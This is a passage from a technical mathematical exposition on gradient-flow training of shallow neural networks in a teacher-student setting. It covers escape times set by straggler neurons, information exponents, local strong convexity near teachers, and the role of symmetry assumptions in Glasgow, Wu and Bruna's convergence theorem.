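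### Stragglers set the pace for the whole network

We can estimate the residual heuristically by counting each neuron as either still near the equator, where it contributes almost nothing to the fit, or already at the teacher, where it contributes fully. The residual is then the share of neurons still near the equator.

All neurons feel the same residual, so it acts as a common clock. Define $s=\int_0^tR_u\,du$. A neuron escapes when $s$ reaches $1/(k(k-2)\alpha_0^{k-2})$, so the neurons still waiting at that moment are those that started below

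$$a=\big(k(k-2)s\big)^{-1/(k-2)}.$$

For small $a$, their share is about $a\sqrt{2d/\pi}$. Setting this share equal to the error $\delta$ gives $s$ as a function of $\delta$. To return to real time, divide each increment of $s$ by the residual at that moment and add up. The result is

$$T(\delta)\approx\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\Big(\frac{2d}{\pi}\Big)^{(k-2)/2}\delta^{-(k-1)}.$$

Neurons with little initial alignment slow convergence in two ways. Reaching an error of $\delta$ requires waiting for neurons with initial alignment of about $\delta/\sqrt d$, which contributes a factor of $\delta^{-(k-2)}$ to the time. By then, the neurons that have already arrived have reduced the residual to $\delta$. This cancels most of the pull on the remaining neurons and slows them by a further factor of $1/\delta$.

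For $k=4$ the formula is $T\approx d/(6\pi\delta^3)$, so halving $\delta$ multiplies the time by eight. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical neuron escapes after about 1,250 units of the common clock. The network takes about 66,000 units to reach an error of 0.2 and about 530,000 to reach 0.1.

### What Glasgow, Wu and Bruna prove

Theorem 2 of Glasgow and colleagues confirms this scaling as an upper bound. With $T(\delta)$ the first time at which the loss of the infinite-width network is at most $\delta^2$, they prove

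$$T(\delta)=O\big(d^{(k^*-2)/2}\,\delta^{-(k^*-1)}\big).$$

The powers of $d$ and $\delta$ match those of the heuristic. The paper's introduction gives the convergence time as $d^{k^*/2}$, which is larger by a factor of $d$, but the theorem and its proof support the smaller power, as do the slides *Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow NNs beyond Logarithmic time* by Glasgow, Wu and Bruna.

The theorem has these conditions:

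- The inputs are Gaussian and the neurons start uniformly distributed on the sphere.
- The activation is an even polynomial of some degree $K$, and the teacher uses the same one.
- Its Hermite coefficients are non-negative, with the lowest one bounded away from zero, and $k^*\ge4$.
- The dimension is large enough for the given $\delta$, $K$ and bounds on the coefficients.

The sign condition seems unnecessary, because when teacher and student share an activation, the coefficients enter the kernel only as squares. The last condition is more restrictive than it sounds, and the proof shows why.

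The alignment equation ignored the orthogonal part of the repulsion, which is safe only if few neurons are in transit at any moment. A neuron halfway to the teacher still has a large orthogonal component, which pushes neurons that lag behind back towards the equator. The proof in the paper's Appendix D therefore uses an extra hypothesis that, at every time up to $T(\delta)$, at most a share $\iota=\delta^{6K^2}$ of neurons has alignment between $\iota$ and $1-\iota$. Under this hypothesis, the true velocity is at least $1-\sqrt\iota$ times the one in the alignment equation, except for neurons that start extremely close to the equator.

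To show that the hypothesis keeps holding, the proof tracks the gap between two neurons. This gap grows roughly in proportion to $(\alpha_t/\alpha_0)^{k^*-1}$, so neurons that start near each other are far apart by the time they leave. Only neurons that start within a very narrow band can be in transit together. The share of neurons in that band is of order $d^{-(k^*-2)/2}$, which is $1/d$ for $k^*=4$, times a factor that grows exponentially in $1/\delta$ (up to logarithms). To outweigh this factor, the proof as written needs $d$ to be exponentially large in roughly $1/\delta$.

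The rest of the proof is close to the heuristic but cruder. The residual stays at least of order $\delta$ until $T(\delta)$, so the proof uses that value for the whole period. A neuron with initial alignment $\alpha_0$ then arrives at a teacher within a time of order $1/(\delta\alpha_0^{k^*-2})$. All but a fraction $\delta/4$ of the neurons start with alignment at least of order $\delta/\sqrt d$, and substituting this alignment for $\alpha_0$ gives the theorem. Using the final residual throughout increases the time bound by only a constant factor, because the residual is near its final value for most of the period.

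### What happens at a fixed dimension

The theorem fixes $\delta$ and takes $d$ large. If one fixes $d$ and lets training continue, the $\delta^{-3}$ law for $k=4$ should eventually give way to a faster one. Averaging the kernel for $h_4$ over the orthogonal directions, without dropping anything, gives a neuron near the equator the additional velocity

$$\alpha\Big(\frac{12\,\mathbb{E}[(1-\beta^2)^2]}{d^2-1}-\frac{12\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^2(1-\beta^2)]}{d-1}\Big),$$

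where $\beta$ is the alignment of a random member of the population. The first term comes mostly from neurons still near the equator, which push one another off it. The second comes mostly from neurons in transit. For a uniform population, the two cancel exactly.

Once most neurons have arrived, few are in transit and the first term is about $12\alpha R_t/d^2$. It exceeds the cubic pull $4\alpha^3R_t$ for neurons with alignment below about $\sqrt3/d$, which make up about $1.4/\sqrt d$ of the initial population. When the error falls to that level, the alignment of the remaining neurons starts to grow exponentially on the common clock. The earlier reasoning then gives $\delta\approx d^2/(12t)$, and the loss falls like $t^{-2}$ instead of $t^{-2/3}$. This argument is also heuristic, but it is consistent with the earlier result that an atomic limit rules out decay much faster than $t^{-2}$. The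 faster rate would also bring the single-teacher problem within reach of Glasgow and Bruna's lemma on limit positions, for which $t^{-2/3}$ is too slow.

In 32 dimensions the changeover comes early, at an error of about 0.24. The 400 time units for a straggler therefore illustrate how steeply the escape time depends on the starting position, but do not predict when such a neuron would leave in a real network of that dimension, because both corrections can be several times larger than the cubic pull on it.

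### Why an information exponent of 2 is different

For $k=2$ the pull is proportional to $\alpha$ itself, and the alignment equation becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}}=2R_t.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every neuron, so all the ratios $\alpha/\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$ grow by a common factor, just as $\tan\theta$ shrank by a common factor in the example on the circle. With residual 1 in 32 dimensions, a typical neuron reaches $\alpha=1/\sqrt2$ after 0.9 time units, and one that starts with a tenth of the typical alignment takes 2.0. For $k=4$ these times were 4 and 400. The typical escape time is about $\frac14\log d$, and a smaller initial alignment adds only a logarithmic delay.

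Neurons with this exponent leave the saddle almost together, but the last to leave still determine the final approach. After the initial escape, the share of neurons with $\alpha$ still small gives $R_t\approx1/(2t)$. This agrees with the general formula at $k=2$, $T\approx1/(2\delta)$, and with the $1/(8t^2)$ loss on the circle, where the loss is half the squared residual.

Glasgow and colleagues exclude $k^*=2$ because the neurons escape simultaneously, which breaks one of their assumptions about how errors spread between neurons. The mean-field dynamics are easier in this case.

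Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent*, had already analysed a problem of this type. Their target is an unknown even quartic polynomial of $w^*\cdot x$, the activation is another quartic, and the inputs are uniform on the sphere. They bound the time to reach relative error $\epsilon$ by a term proportional to $\log d$ plus a term nearly proportional to $1/\epsilon$, apart from powers of $\log\log d$. This is faster than the time of order $d$ for $h_4$ because their target must also have a quadratic component, which gets the neurons off the equator.

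The analysis divides training into three phases. In the first, the quadratic part dominates and essentially all neurons grow by the same factor, about $\sqrt d/(\log d)^2$, while the loss hardly changes. In the second, which is short, many neurons become substantially aligned and the loss falls quickly. In the third, the quadratic and quartic errors can have opposite signs, and there is a new danger that the velocity vanishes at some intermediate alignment, where all the neurons might collect.

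To rule this out, they track how much neurons differ in $\log(\alpha/\sqrt{1-\alpha^2})$. For a purely quadratic problem these differences are constant. In their problem, the differences grow during the first two phases, because the quartic part pushes neurons that are already ahead more strongly. If the quadratic error reaches zero first, the differences keep growing, which keeps the population too spread out to get stuck. If the quartic error reaches zero first, the differences shrink, and the proof needs a separate argument.

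The neurons in this problem do not converge to the teacher. Mahankali and colleagues assume that the quadratic part of the target is weak relative to the activation, so a perfect fit requires neurons that are only partly aligned with $w^*$ and spread evenly in the orthogonal directions. Their result therefore supports the account of the escape but is not evidence for or against atomic limits.

### The information exponent and the single neuron

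The idea that the flatness of the loss near the equator determines learning time comes from work on a single neuron. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) trained one vector on the sphere by online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once, and studied how many examples it needs to find the hidden direction. They defined the information exponent as the degree of the first non-zero term in the Taylor expansion of the loss around the equator, which agrees with the Hermite definition here.

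| Information exponent | Early motion (residual 1) | Typical escape time | Examples needed by one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d\alpha/dt\approx1$ | about 1 | $d$ |
| 2 | $d\alpha/dt\approx2\alpha$ | $\frac14\log d$ | $d\log d$ |
| $k\ge3$ | $d\alpha/dt\approx k\alpha^{k-1}$ | $d^{(k-2)/2}/(k(k-2))$ | $d^{k-1}$ |

The last column omits some logarithmic factors. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that these numbers of examples are sufficient up to such factors, and that with far fewer the alignment stays near zero. Once the alignment reaches any fixed positive value, a number of examples proportional to $d$ can bring it close to 1. For exponents of 2 or more, the initial search therefore uses almost all the data.

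The last two columns measure different things but are consistent. Noise in single-example gradients limits the step size. For $k\ge3$, $d^{k-1}$ examples at the largest step size that Ben Arous and colleagues allow correspond to a gradient-flow time of about $d^{(k-2)/2}$. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) shows what goes wrong with much larger steps, proportional to $1/d$, when the vector's length can change. The alignment, multiplied by $\sqrt d$, then follows a random process. For exponents of 3 or more, this process keeps pulling the alignment back towards zero if the length starts at its equilibrium value. For exponent 2, it can pull the alignment towards or away from zero. In phase retrieval, where the activation is $z^2$, the direction depends on the step size and the label noise.

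A single neuron is also not slowed by stragglers. Its repulsion from itself is constant on the sphere, so its residual stays at 1, and after the escape it approaches the teacher exponentially fast. The factor $\delta^{-(k-1)}$ in $T(\delta)$ appears only when a population has to fit the target together. A population is still useful because a single neuron can fit the target only if the target's nonlinearity matches the neuron's activation.

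### Several directions and staircase functions

When a target depends on several hidden directions, learning one can make the next easier to learn. This happens with staircase functions, whose terms introduce new directions one at a time, as in $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$. The linear term pulls neurons towards the first direction at a constant rate. The term $x_1x_2$ pulls a neuron towards the second direction in proportion to the neuron's alignment with the first, so this pull is weak at the start and strong once the neuron has learned $x_1$. The neuron then learns the third direction in the same way. By contrast, for the target $x_1x_2x_3$, the pull towards each direction is proportional to the product of the neuron's alignments with the other two. Both are tiny at the start, so the loss is as flat there as for any target with exponent 3.

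The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) credits Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz with studying how shallow networks learn functions with this staircase property. A target's "leap" is the largest number of new directions the network has to learn at once. In the mean-field limit, a constant training time is enough for targets with a leap of 1. Mahankali and colleagues point out that Abbe and co-authors, in their 2022 analysis, train the hidden layer only for such a constant time and then train the output weights separately. If the leap is larger, training reaches another saddle partway through and stays near it for a time that grows as a power of the dimension.

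The problem is simpler with several teachers of the same kind. With $n$ orthogonal teachers of masses $p_j$ and activation $h_4$, a neuron's alignment $\alpha_j$ with teacher $j$ follows $d\alpha_j/dt\approx4p_j\alpha_j^3$ as long as the repulsion is negligible. The neuron would therefore escape towards teacher $j$ after a time of $1/(8p_j\alpha_{j,0}^2)$, and it goes to the teacher for which this time is shortest, the one with the largest $p_j\alpha_{j,0}^2$. For equal masses, this is the teacher it started closest to, and each alignment grows $n$ times more slowly than it would with a single teacher. Neurons that start almost equally close to two teachers linger near a saddle between them, but this saddle is not flat, so they leave it exponentially fast and the delay is only logarithmic. The slowest neurons are still those that start nearly orthogonal to every teacher.

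With an information exponent of 2, however, all neurons turn first towards the heaviest teacher, wherever they started. Near the equator, each neuron moves approximately like a vector under repeated multiplication by the matrix $\sum_jp_jw_j^*w_j^{*\top}$, so its alignment with teacher $j$ grows like $e^{2p_jt}$ for $\sigma=h_2$. Two recent works find the same behaviour for more general targets. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes a network that moves from saddle to saddle, learning the leading directions of a correlation matrix one after another. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) also starts from the observation that neurons evolve almost independently at first, each like a power iteration. It proves that training layer by layer can learn a broad class of such targets with a number of examples proportional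 to $d$ and a training time proportional to $d^2$.

The 2025 result depends on stopping first-layer training at an intermediate time. If power iteration continued, all the neurons would converge on the strongest direction and lose the weaker ones. When a network with fixed output weights trains without interruption, only repulsion between neurons can redistribute them, and neither work gives a time for these neurons to settle on their teachers.

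## How neurons contract onto a teacher once they are near it

Neurons arrive near a teacher at different distances and from different sides. They can converge to a single point only if the flow keeps bringing neighbouring neurons together, even as the error that drives them disappears.

### Local strong convexity

Let $B_\tau$ be the set of points on the sphere within distance $\tau$ of some teacher. Glasgow and colleagues call a problem $(C,\tau)$-locally strongly convex up to time $T$ if, for every $t\le T$ and every neuron with $\xi_t(w)\in B_\tau$,

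$$D_t(w)\preceq-C\sqrt{L(\rho_t)}\,P_{\xi_t(w)}.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that $v^\top D_t(w)v\le-C\sqrt{L(\rho_t)}\,\|v\|^2$ for every direction $v$ tangent to the sphere at the neuron. Because the local Hessian $D_t$ is minus the second derivative of the potential $U$ along the sphere, $U$ must curve upwards near a teacher by at least $C\sqrt{L(\rho_t)}$ in every tangent direction.

If two neurons are close to the same teacher, the distance between them shrinks at a relative rate of at least $C\sqrt L$. A small error in a neuron's position shrinks in the same way, which is why the condition matters for networks of finite width. With an even activation, $-w^*$ counts as a teacher too.

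The strength of the pull has to fade with the loss. Written in terms of the network's error, the potential is

$$U(w)=-\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(x)-f_\rho(x))\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big].$$

When the network matches the target exactly, $U$ is zero everywhere on the sphere, so nothing pulls the neurons in any direction. For smooth kernels, Glasgow and Bruna's bound on $D_t$ is also proportional to $\sqrt L$, so local strong convexity requires the strongest pull possible, up to a constant. Glasgow and colleagues point out that a pull of fixed strength would require a strongly convex regulariser. Earlier mean-field analyses assumed one, but only in the limit $t\to\infty$.

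### The pull of a single teacher

For one teacher and the activation $h_k$ with even $k$, write the alignment as $\alpha=\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle to the nearer of $w^*$ and $-w^*$. The alignment equation becomes

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}\approx-k\,R_t\cos^{k-1}\theta\,\sin\theta\approx-k\,R_t\,\theta,$$

with the second approximation valid for small angles. Differentiating the velocity gives the eigenvalues of $D_t$. In the direction of the teacher the eigenvalue is $-kR_t\cos^{k-2}\theta\,(1-k\sin^2\theta)$, and in every direction perpendicular to that it is $-kR_t\cos^k\theta$. At the teacher itself they are all $-kR_t$. Since $\sqrt{L}\approx R_t$ in high dimension, the condition holds with $C$ close to $k$ if $\tau$ is small.

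For $k=4$, the first eigenvalue changes sign 30 degrees from the teacher. A neuron further out still moves towards the teacher, but a neuron just ahead of it moves faster, so the distance between them grows. Local strong convexity therefore covers a smaller region than attraction. Glasgow and colleagues prove the condition for their single-teacher problem within a distance of $1/(5K)$, where $K$ is the degree of the activation. For $K=4$, that is about 3 degrees. The proof requires a sufficiently high dimension and covers the time until the loss reaches the chosen level $\delta^2$.

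### When every neuron is already near the teacher

Suppose that all neurons are close to the teacher and evenly spread around it. Let $g=\mathbb{E}[1-\alpha]\approx\frac12\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]$ be the mean gap. To leading order the residual is $R_t\approx kg$, and every squared angle shrinks at the relative rate $2kR_t$, so

$$\frac{dg}{dt}\approx-2kR_t\,g\approx-2k^2g^2,\qquad g\approx\frac{1}{2k^2t},\qquad L\approx\frac{1}{4k^2t^2}.$$

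For $k=4$ the gap is $1/(32t)$ and the loss is $1/(64t^2)$. After 100 time units the root-mean-square angle is about 1.4 degrees. Convergence is slow because the error that pulls the neurons in shrinks as they contract. All the angles shrink by a common factor proportional to $t^{-1/2}$, so the population keeps its shape while it contracts. The strength of the pull is $kR_t\approx1/(2t)$, whose integral diverges, as the integral criterion for atoms requires.

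A group of neurons that is not centered on the teacher first shifts toward it as a whole. Let $\bar x$ be the neurons' average displacement from the teacher. To lowest order, every neuron has the same velocity, $-k\bar x$, and the loss is $k\|\bar x\|^2$. The average displacement therefore decays like $e^{-kt}$, while the differences between neurons hardly change. This fast correction comes from the interaction Hessian $H_t$, and the local Hessian controls only the slow contraction that follows.

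Local strong convexity fails during the fast phase. In this phase, $\sqrt L$ is proportional to the displacement, but the curvature of the potential is only of the order of the displacement squared. A uniform initialization avoids this problem because symmetry keeps the neurons evenly spread around the teacher's axis.

### While stragglers remain

From a uniform start with $k\ge4$, stragglers near the equator keep the residual large. The heuristic estimate of the convergence time gives

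$$R_t\approx\Big(\frac{A}{t}\Big)^{1/(k-1)},\qquad A=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\Big(\frac{2d}{\pi}\Big)^{(k-2)/2}.$$

Integrating $d\theta/dt=-kR_t\theta$ for a neuron that has already arrived gives

$$\theta_t\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{k(k-1)}{k-2}\,A^{1/(k-1)}\,t^{(k-2)/(k-1)}\Big).$$

This is a stretched exponential, whose exponent grows like a power of $t$ smaller than one ($t^{2/3}$ for $k=4$). It still decays far faster than $t^{-1/2}$. In 10,000 dimensions, the error takes about 460,000 time units to fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and during that period the angle between the teacher and a neuron near it shrinks by a factor of $e$ at least every 2.5 units.

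Glasgow and colleagues prove the weaker statement that, until the loss reaches $\delta^2$, the gap $1-\alpha$ of a neuron near the teacher decays exponentially at a rate at least proportional to $\delta$. Their convergence theorem gives only an upper bound on the residual, so the stretched exponential depends on the heuristic estimate.

At very long times in a fixed dimension, the residual for $k=4$ should follow the faster law $d^2/(12t)$. Angles near the teacher then shrink like $t^{-d^2/3}$, which is about $t^{-341}$ in 32 dimensions.

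For $k=2$ the stragglers have a milder effect. They double the residual, from about $1/(4t)$ to about $1/(2t)$, and make the angles of neurons near the teacher shrink like $1/t$ instead of $t^{-1/2}$. The circle example with $r=1$ gives an exact check, since its loss would fall like $1/(32t^2)$ if all neurons started near the teacher, a quarter of its value from an even start.

In a finite network, the supply of late-arriving neurons eventually runs out. With $m$ neurons, a single neuron left near the equator keeps the residual at about $1/m$. If that neuron also reaches the teacher, the $t^{-2}$ law then holds, with a somewhat different constant because the last neurons to arrive are not spread evenly around the teacher.

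### Several teachers share the error unevenly

With several orthogonal teachers and $k\ge4$, each teacher has its own residual, $r_j=p_j-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[(w\cdot w_j^*)^k]$, which is roughly the mass of neurons still missing near teacher $j$. The pull near that teacher is $k\,r_j\theta$, while $\sqrt L\approx(\sum_jr_j^2)^{1/2}$ combines all the residuals. If $n$ equal teachers gain mass at the same rate, the condition holds with $C$ close to $k/\sqrt n$.

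The condition can fail when teachers have unequal masses. Take $k=4$ and two orthogonal teachers with masses 0.9 and 0.1. Early in training, a neuron moves toward the teacher with the larger $p_j\alpha_j^2$, so about 20% of a uniform population moves toward the second teacher. That teacher needs only 10%. Once it has them, $r_2$ is close to zero, but the first teacher still has too few neurons. The loss is then well above zero while the pull at the second teacher has almost vanished, so no fixed $C$ works.

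Glasgow and colleagues expect the condition to hold for a test problem with six random teachers in six dimensions, which lacks this kind of symmetry, but do not prove it.

### Why the condition requires atoms

Suppose the teachers fill a great circle of the sphere, and let $u(\varphi)$ be the velocity along the circle of a neuron at angle $\varphi$. Local strong convexity would require $du/d\varphi\le-C\sqrt L$ everywhere on the circle. But $u$ returns to its initial value after a full turn, so its derivative averages to zero, and the inequality fails somewhere whenever the loss is positive. If the teachers are spread evenly and the neurons start uniformly distributed, symmetry makes $u$ zero everywhere, so neurons can be drawn strongly onto the circle but do not move along it.

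The same conflict arises on an open curve, where the integral criterion again requires $\int_0^\infty\sqrt{L_t}\,dt=\infty$. Under local strong convexity, the distance between neighbouring neurons would shrink at least as fast as $\exp(-C\int\sqrt{L_t}\,dt)$, which tends to zero. The neurons would then collect at isolated points, but they must stay spread along the curve to fit the target.

Glasgow and colleagues simulated six problems and expect four of them to satisfy the condition: the single teacher with $\mathrm{He}_4$, the six random teachers, a staircase function and a four-bit parity function. The two exceptions are teachers spread over a circle and a single-index target whose function differs from the activation.

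### The structured condition

The proof of their main theorem needs more than a lower bound on the pull. Let $V$ be the space spanned by the teachers. For a neuron near a teacher, let $\Pi_V$ project onto the directions in $V$ orthogonal to that teacher, and let $\Pi_\perp$ project onto the directions orthogonal to all of $V$. Local strong convexity is "structured" if there are numbers $c_t^1,c_t^2\ge C\sqrt{L(\rho_t)}$, the same for all neurons in $B_\tau$, such that

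$$\big\|D_t(w)+c_t^1\Pi_V+c_t^2\Pi_\perp\big\|\le\frac{C\sqrt{L(\rho_t)}}{2\sqrt{N}}+C_{\rm reg}\tau.$$

Here $C_{\rm reg}$ measures the smoothness of the problem, and $N$ is the smaller of the number of teachers and $(\dim V)^{2K+1}$. The paper prints $D_t$ with the opposite sign and omits $\sqrt L$ from the lower bound on $c_t^1$ and $c_t^2$, but its proof uses the version above.

The pull can have one strength within the teachers' space and another outside it, but otherwise it must be nearly the same in every direction and at every teacher, because the proof tracks weighted averages of the neurons' position errors. These averages shrink with the errors when the pull is the same for all neurons, but if it varies, errors that cancel in an average can stop cancelling, and the average can grow even though every error shrinks.

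For Gaussian inputs and a two-dimensional $V$, the form follows from geometry. At a teacher, only one direction in $V$ is tangent to the sphere, so the pull within $V$ is a single number. Rotations that fix every point of $V$ leave the input distribution, the target and a uniform start unchanged, so the pull is equally strong in every direction orthogonal to $V$. Reflections rule out coupling between these directions and $V$. Because the kernel is smooth, the same structure holds approximately near the teacher, which accounts for the term $C_{\rm reg}\tau$.

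If $V$ has three or more dimensions, a teacher has several tangent directions within $V$, and the pull can differ between them. For orthogonal teachers with $h_4$ and equal residuals, the pull is the same in all of these directions, apart from small effects of neurons in transit. Glasgow and colleagues do not know exactly when the structured condition holds, and they expect it to fail for many problems that lack symmetry. They regard the condition as an artefact of their proof.

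### ReLU networks with a few neurons

Finite student networks can converge at a different rate. Zhu, Liu and Cevher (*How do students become teachers*, 2024) analysed a constant number of ReLU student neurons learning a constant number of ReLU teacher neurons from Gaussian inputs. They divided training into alignment, tangential growth and local convergence, and proved that the excess loss falls like $T^{-3}$ after $T$ steps of gradient descent. The students form groups, one for each teacher, and training balances their lengths within each group. Earlier results covered one student with one teacher (Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) and several students with one teacher (Xu and Du, 2023).

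A symmetric pair of students shows where the third power comes from. Let two ReLU students of trainable length lie at angles $\pm\theta$ from a teacher of length one, with outputs that add up instead of being averaged. Once their weight vectors sum to the teacher's, the network is exact on every input for which both students and the teacher are active, or all three are inactive. Errors occur only in the thin wedge of inputs between the students' boundaries. The probability of this wedge is proportional to $\theta$ and the error inside it is of order $\theta$, so the mean squared error is of order $\theta^3$. On the time scale used here,

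$$L\approx\frac{\theta^3}{3\pi},\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}\approx-\frac{\theta^2}{\pi},\qquad \theta\approx\frac{\pi}{t},\qquad L\approx\frac{\pi^2}{3t^3}.$$

With a smooth activation, a symmetric spread of size $\theta$ produces a loss $L$ of order $\theta^4$, and the contraction rate is of order $\sqrt L$. With ReLU the contraction rate is of order $L^{1/3}$, which is much larger when the loss is small. The bound $\|D_t\|\le C\sqrt L$ does not cover ReLU, so the faster rate does not contradict it.

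The third power does not come from training the lengths. If the students had fixed lengths, their combined output would fall slightly short of the teacher's, but this would add only a term of order $\theta^4$ to the loss.

Training the output weights matters more when the activation is smooth. With $h_4$ and fixed output weights, the shortfall pulls the neurons together. If the output weights are also trained, they soon make up the shortfall, and the remaining pull is weaker by a factor of about $2(d-1)/3$. The loss still falls like $t^{-2}$, but it is larger by the same factor.

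The $T^{-3}$ analysis covers the period after the students have begun to align with the teachers. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) class the 2025 version of this analysis with results that assume local convergence and so skip the earlier stage, in which the students separate. They study that stage for two students and two unit-length teachers at most 90 degrees apart. In this setting, every critical point of the loss where both students are non-zero is either a global minimum or a saddle, which settles a 2017 conjecture by Tian for these angles.

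When both students start small, they first turn towards the bisector of the teachers. If only the teachers' attraction acted, this would be the best direction even for a student that started right next to a teacher. As the students grow, they repel each other and approach a saddle where both lie on the bisector. They then split, and each goes to a different teacher. Each $h_4$ teacher exerts a local pull from the start, but here there is no such pull until repulsion between the students creates it.

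Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches the teachers from almost every start, but this result gives no rate. They also prove that the time to leave the bisector grows logarithmically with the dimension for structured starts, which occur with constant probability under sufficiently small random initialization. In their experiments, the time to leave the bisector grew by about $\frac12\log d$, while the final descent took almost the same time in every dimension tested.

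The final descent is exponential once each student is close to its own teacher. This follows from the second derivative of the loss. Let $a$ and $b$ be small displacements of the two students. To first order, they change the output by $a\cdot x$ where the first teacher is active and by $b\cdot x$ where the second is. These changes cancel on every input only if $a=b=0$, so the loss curves upwards in every direction, and this curvature does not vanish as the error goes to zero. With two or more students per teacher, the effects of their displacements can cancel to first order. The loss is then flat in some directions, and convergence slows from exponential to $T^{-3}$.

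## What the symmetry assumptions do

When teachers differ in mass or position, one can receive its full share of neurons while another still has too few, and local strong convexity can then fail. Symmetry prevents this by making all teachers equivalent, so they gain neurons at the same rate throughout training. Glasgow and colleagues assume this symmetry in their main theorem. It determines how much mass each teacher receives, and often which teacher a given neuron reaches, but they need it for a technical step in the proof.

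### The assumption in full

A problem consists of a teacher distribution $\rho^*$, an initial distribution $\rho_0$ and a distribution of inputs. Its automorphism group $\mathcal G$ contains every rotation or reflection $g$ that leaves all three unchanged. The assumption has these parts:

- For any two teachers, some map in $\mathcal G$ carries one to the other. Mathematicians call such a group transitive on the teachers.
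- At initialization, the share of neurons that lie equally far from two teachers is zero.
- If $V$ is the space spanned by the teachers, the component of the input in $V$ is independent of the component orthogonal to $V$, and the orthogonal component has mean zero and identity covariance.

A uniform start satisfies the second condition and Gaussian inputs satisfy the third. Together they also make $\mathcal G$ as large as the teachers allow, because every rotation or reflection preserves both the inputs and the start. Transitivity then depends on the geometry of the teachers and on their masses. A map in $\mathcal G$ can send a teacher only to another of equal mass, so transitivity requires all $n$ teachers to have mass $1/n$. This excludes the earlier example with masses 0.9 and 0.1.

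With an even activation, each teacher $w_j^*$ represents the pair $\pm w_j^*$, with half of its mass at each point. For a single teacher, reflection across the equator swaps these two points.

### Equal shares at every moment

Because $g$ preserves the input distribution, $K(gw,gw')=K(w,w')$. It also preserves $\rho^*$, so $F(gw)=F(w)$. If $g$ moves a whole population, it therefore rotates or reflects every neuron's velocity in the same way. Applying $g$ to the entire mean-field flow gives another solution of the same equation with the same start. Since the solution is unique, the two must coincide:

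$$\xi_t(gw)=g\,\xi_t(w).$$

Neurons that start in equivalent positions stay in equivalent positions. Let $A_j$ be the set of starting positions from which neurons converge to teacher $j$. If $g$ maps teacher $i$ to teacher $j$, it also maps $A_i$ to $A_j$, and since $g$ preserves $\rho_0$, the two sets contain equal fractions of the neurons. If almost all neurons converge to the $n$ teachers, then $1/n$ of them converge to each teacher.

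For identifiable teachers, a perfect fit would imply these final shares even without symmetry. Symmetry also makes the shares equal throughout training, so at any time $t$ and for any distance $\tau$, every teacher has the same number of neurons within $\tau$ of it.

The argument does not show whether neurons reach the teachers, and it is exact only at infinite width. Among 1,000 random neurons divided between two teachers, the number on either side typically differs from 500 by about 16.

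### When a neuron ends at the nearest teacher

Suppose $\mathcal G$ contains the reflection that swaps two teachers. This reflection fixes the points of the hyperplane halfway between them. A neuron that starts on one side has a mirror image on the other, and the two remain mirror images. If the neuron reached the hyperplane, it would meet its mirror image there. This cannot happen in finite time when the activation is smooth, so no neuron crosses the hyperplane.

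If $\mathcal G$ contains such a reflection for every pair of neighbouring teachers, each neuron's nearest teacher stays the same throughout training. A neuron that converges to a teacher therefore converges to the one it started closest to.

Glasgow and colleagues state this conclusion for every transitive arrangement, but their argument works only if the arrangement also has the reflection symmetries. For example, the 24 corners of a snub cube form a transitive arrangement because rotations carry any corner to any other, but the solid has no reflection symmetries. With teachers at these corners and an activation that is neither even nor odd, each teacher still receives 1/24 of the converging neurons, but nothing forces the borders between the sets $A_j$ to lie halfway between teachers.

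### Two teachers, orthogonal teachers and rings

Glasgow and colleagues name three kinds of arrangement that satisfy the transitivity condition, and all three have the necessary reflections. For each, the inputs are assumed to be Gaussian, the starting distribution uniform, the masses equal and the activation even.

Two teachers can be at any angle to each other. The points $\pm w_1^*$ and $\pm w_2^*$ are the corners of a rectangle, and reflections across the rectangle's two axes carry any corner to any other. However close the teachers are, the hyperplanes orthogonal to $w_1^*-w_2^*$ and $w_1^*+w_2^*$ divide the sphere into four equal regions, each containing one of these points. If the teachers are 10 degrees apart, each is only 5 degrees from the edge of its region, which spans 90 degrees in the teachers' plane.

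For $n$ orthogonal teachers, $\mathcal G$ contains every permutation of the teachers and every change of sign. A converging neuron ends at the teacher it was most aligned with initially. The alignment equation led to the same conclusion for $h_4$, but only approximately and only while the repulsion was negligible. The symmetry argument holds at all times and for any smooth even activation.

A ring of $n$ equally spaced teachers on a great circle has the symmetries of a regular polygon, so it is transitive too. But whether neurons can converge to the ring depends on the activation. The teachers lie on $N$ lines through the origin, where $N = n$ if $n$ is odd and $N = n/2$ if $n$ is even. The moments of degree $k$ depend on the averages of $\cos j\theta$ and $\sin j\theta$ over the teachers, for even $j$ up to $k$. Because the lines are evenly spaced, these averages are zero unless $j$ is a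 multiple of $2N$. If the activation has no component of degree $2N$ or higher, the ring therefore computes the same function as teachers spread evenly over the whole circle. Degree $2N$, which was sufficient for identifiability in general, is thus also necessary here.

For three equally spaced teachers, $h_4$ is below this degree. As with two orthogonal teachers and $h_2$, the population keeps the full rotational symmetry of the plane and cannot gather at the teachers. Up to scaling, the target is the same as in the circle problem that Glasgow and colleagues simulated. A finite, symmetric set of teachers therefore does not guarantee an atomic limit.

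### Three unevenly spaced teachers

Three teachers of equal mass in a plane, at angles of 0, 30 and 90 degrees, fail the condition. In this example, the activation is even and has a component of degree 6 or higher, so the teachers are identifiable. The gaps between neighbouring teachers' lines are 30, 60 and 90 degrees. Because all three gaps differ, no rotation or reflection that preserves the set of lines carries one teacher's line to another's.

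If every neuron went to the nearest teacher, the shares would be proportional to the angular regions around the three lines:

| Teacher's angle | Share of neurons that start nearest to it | Share needed for a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 30° | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 90° | 5/12 | 1/3 |

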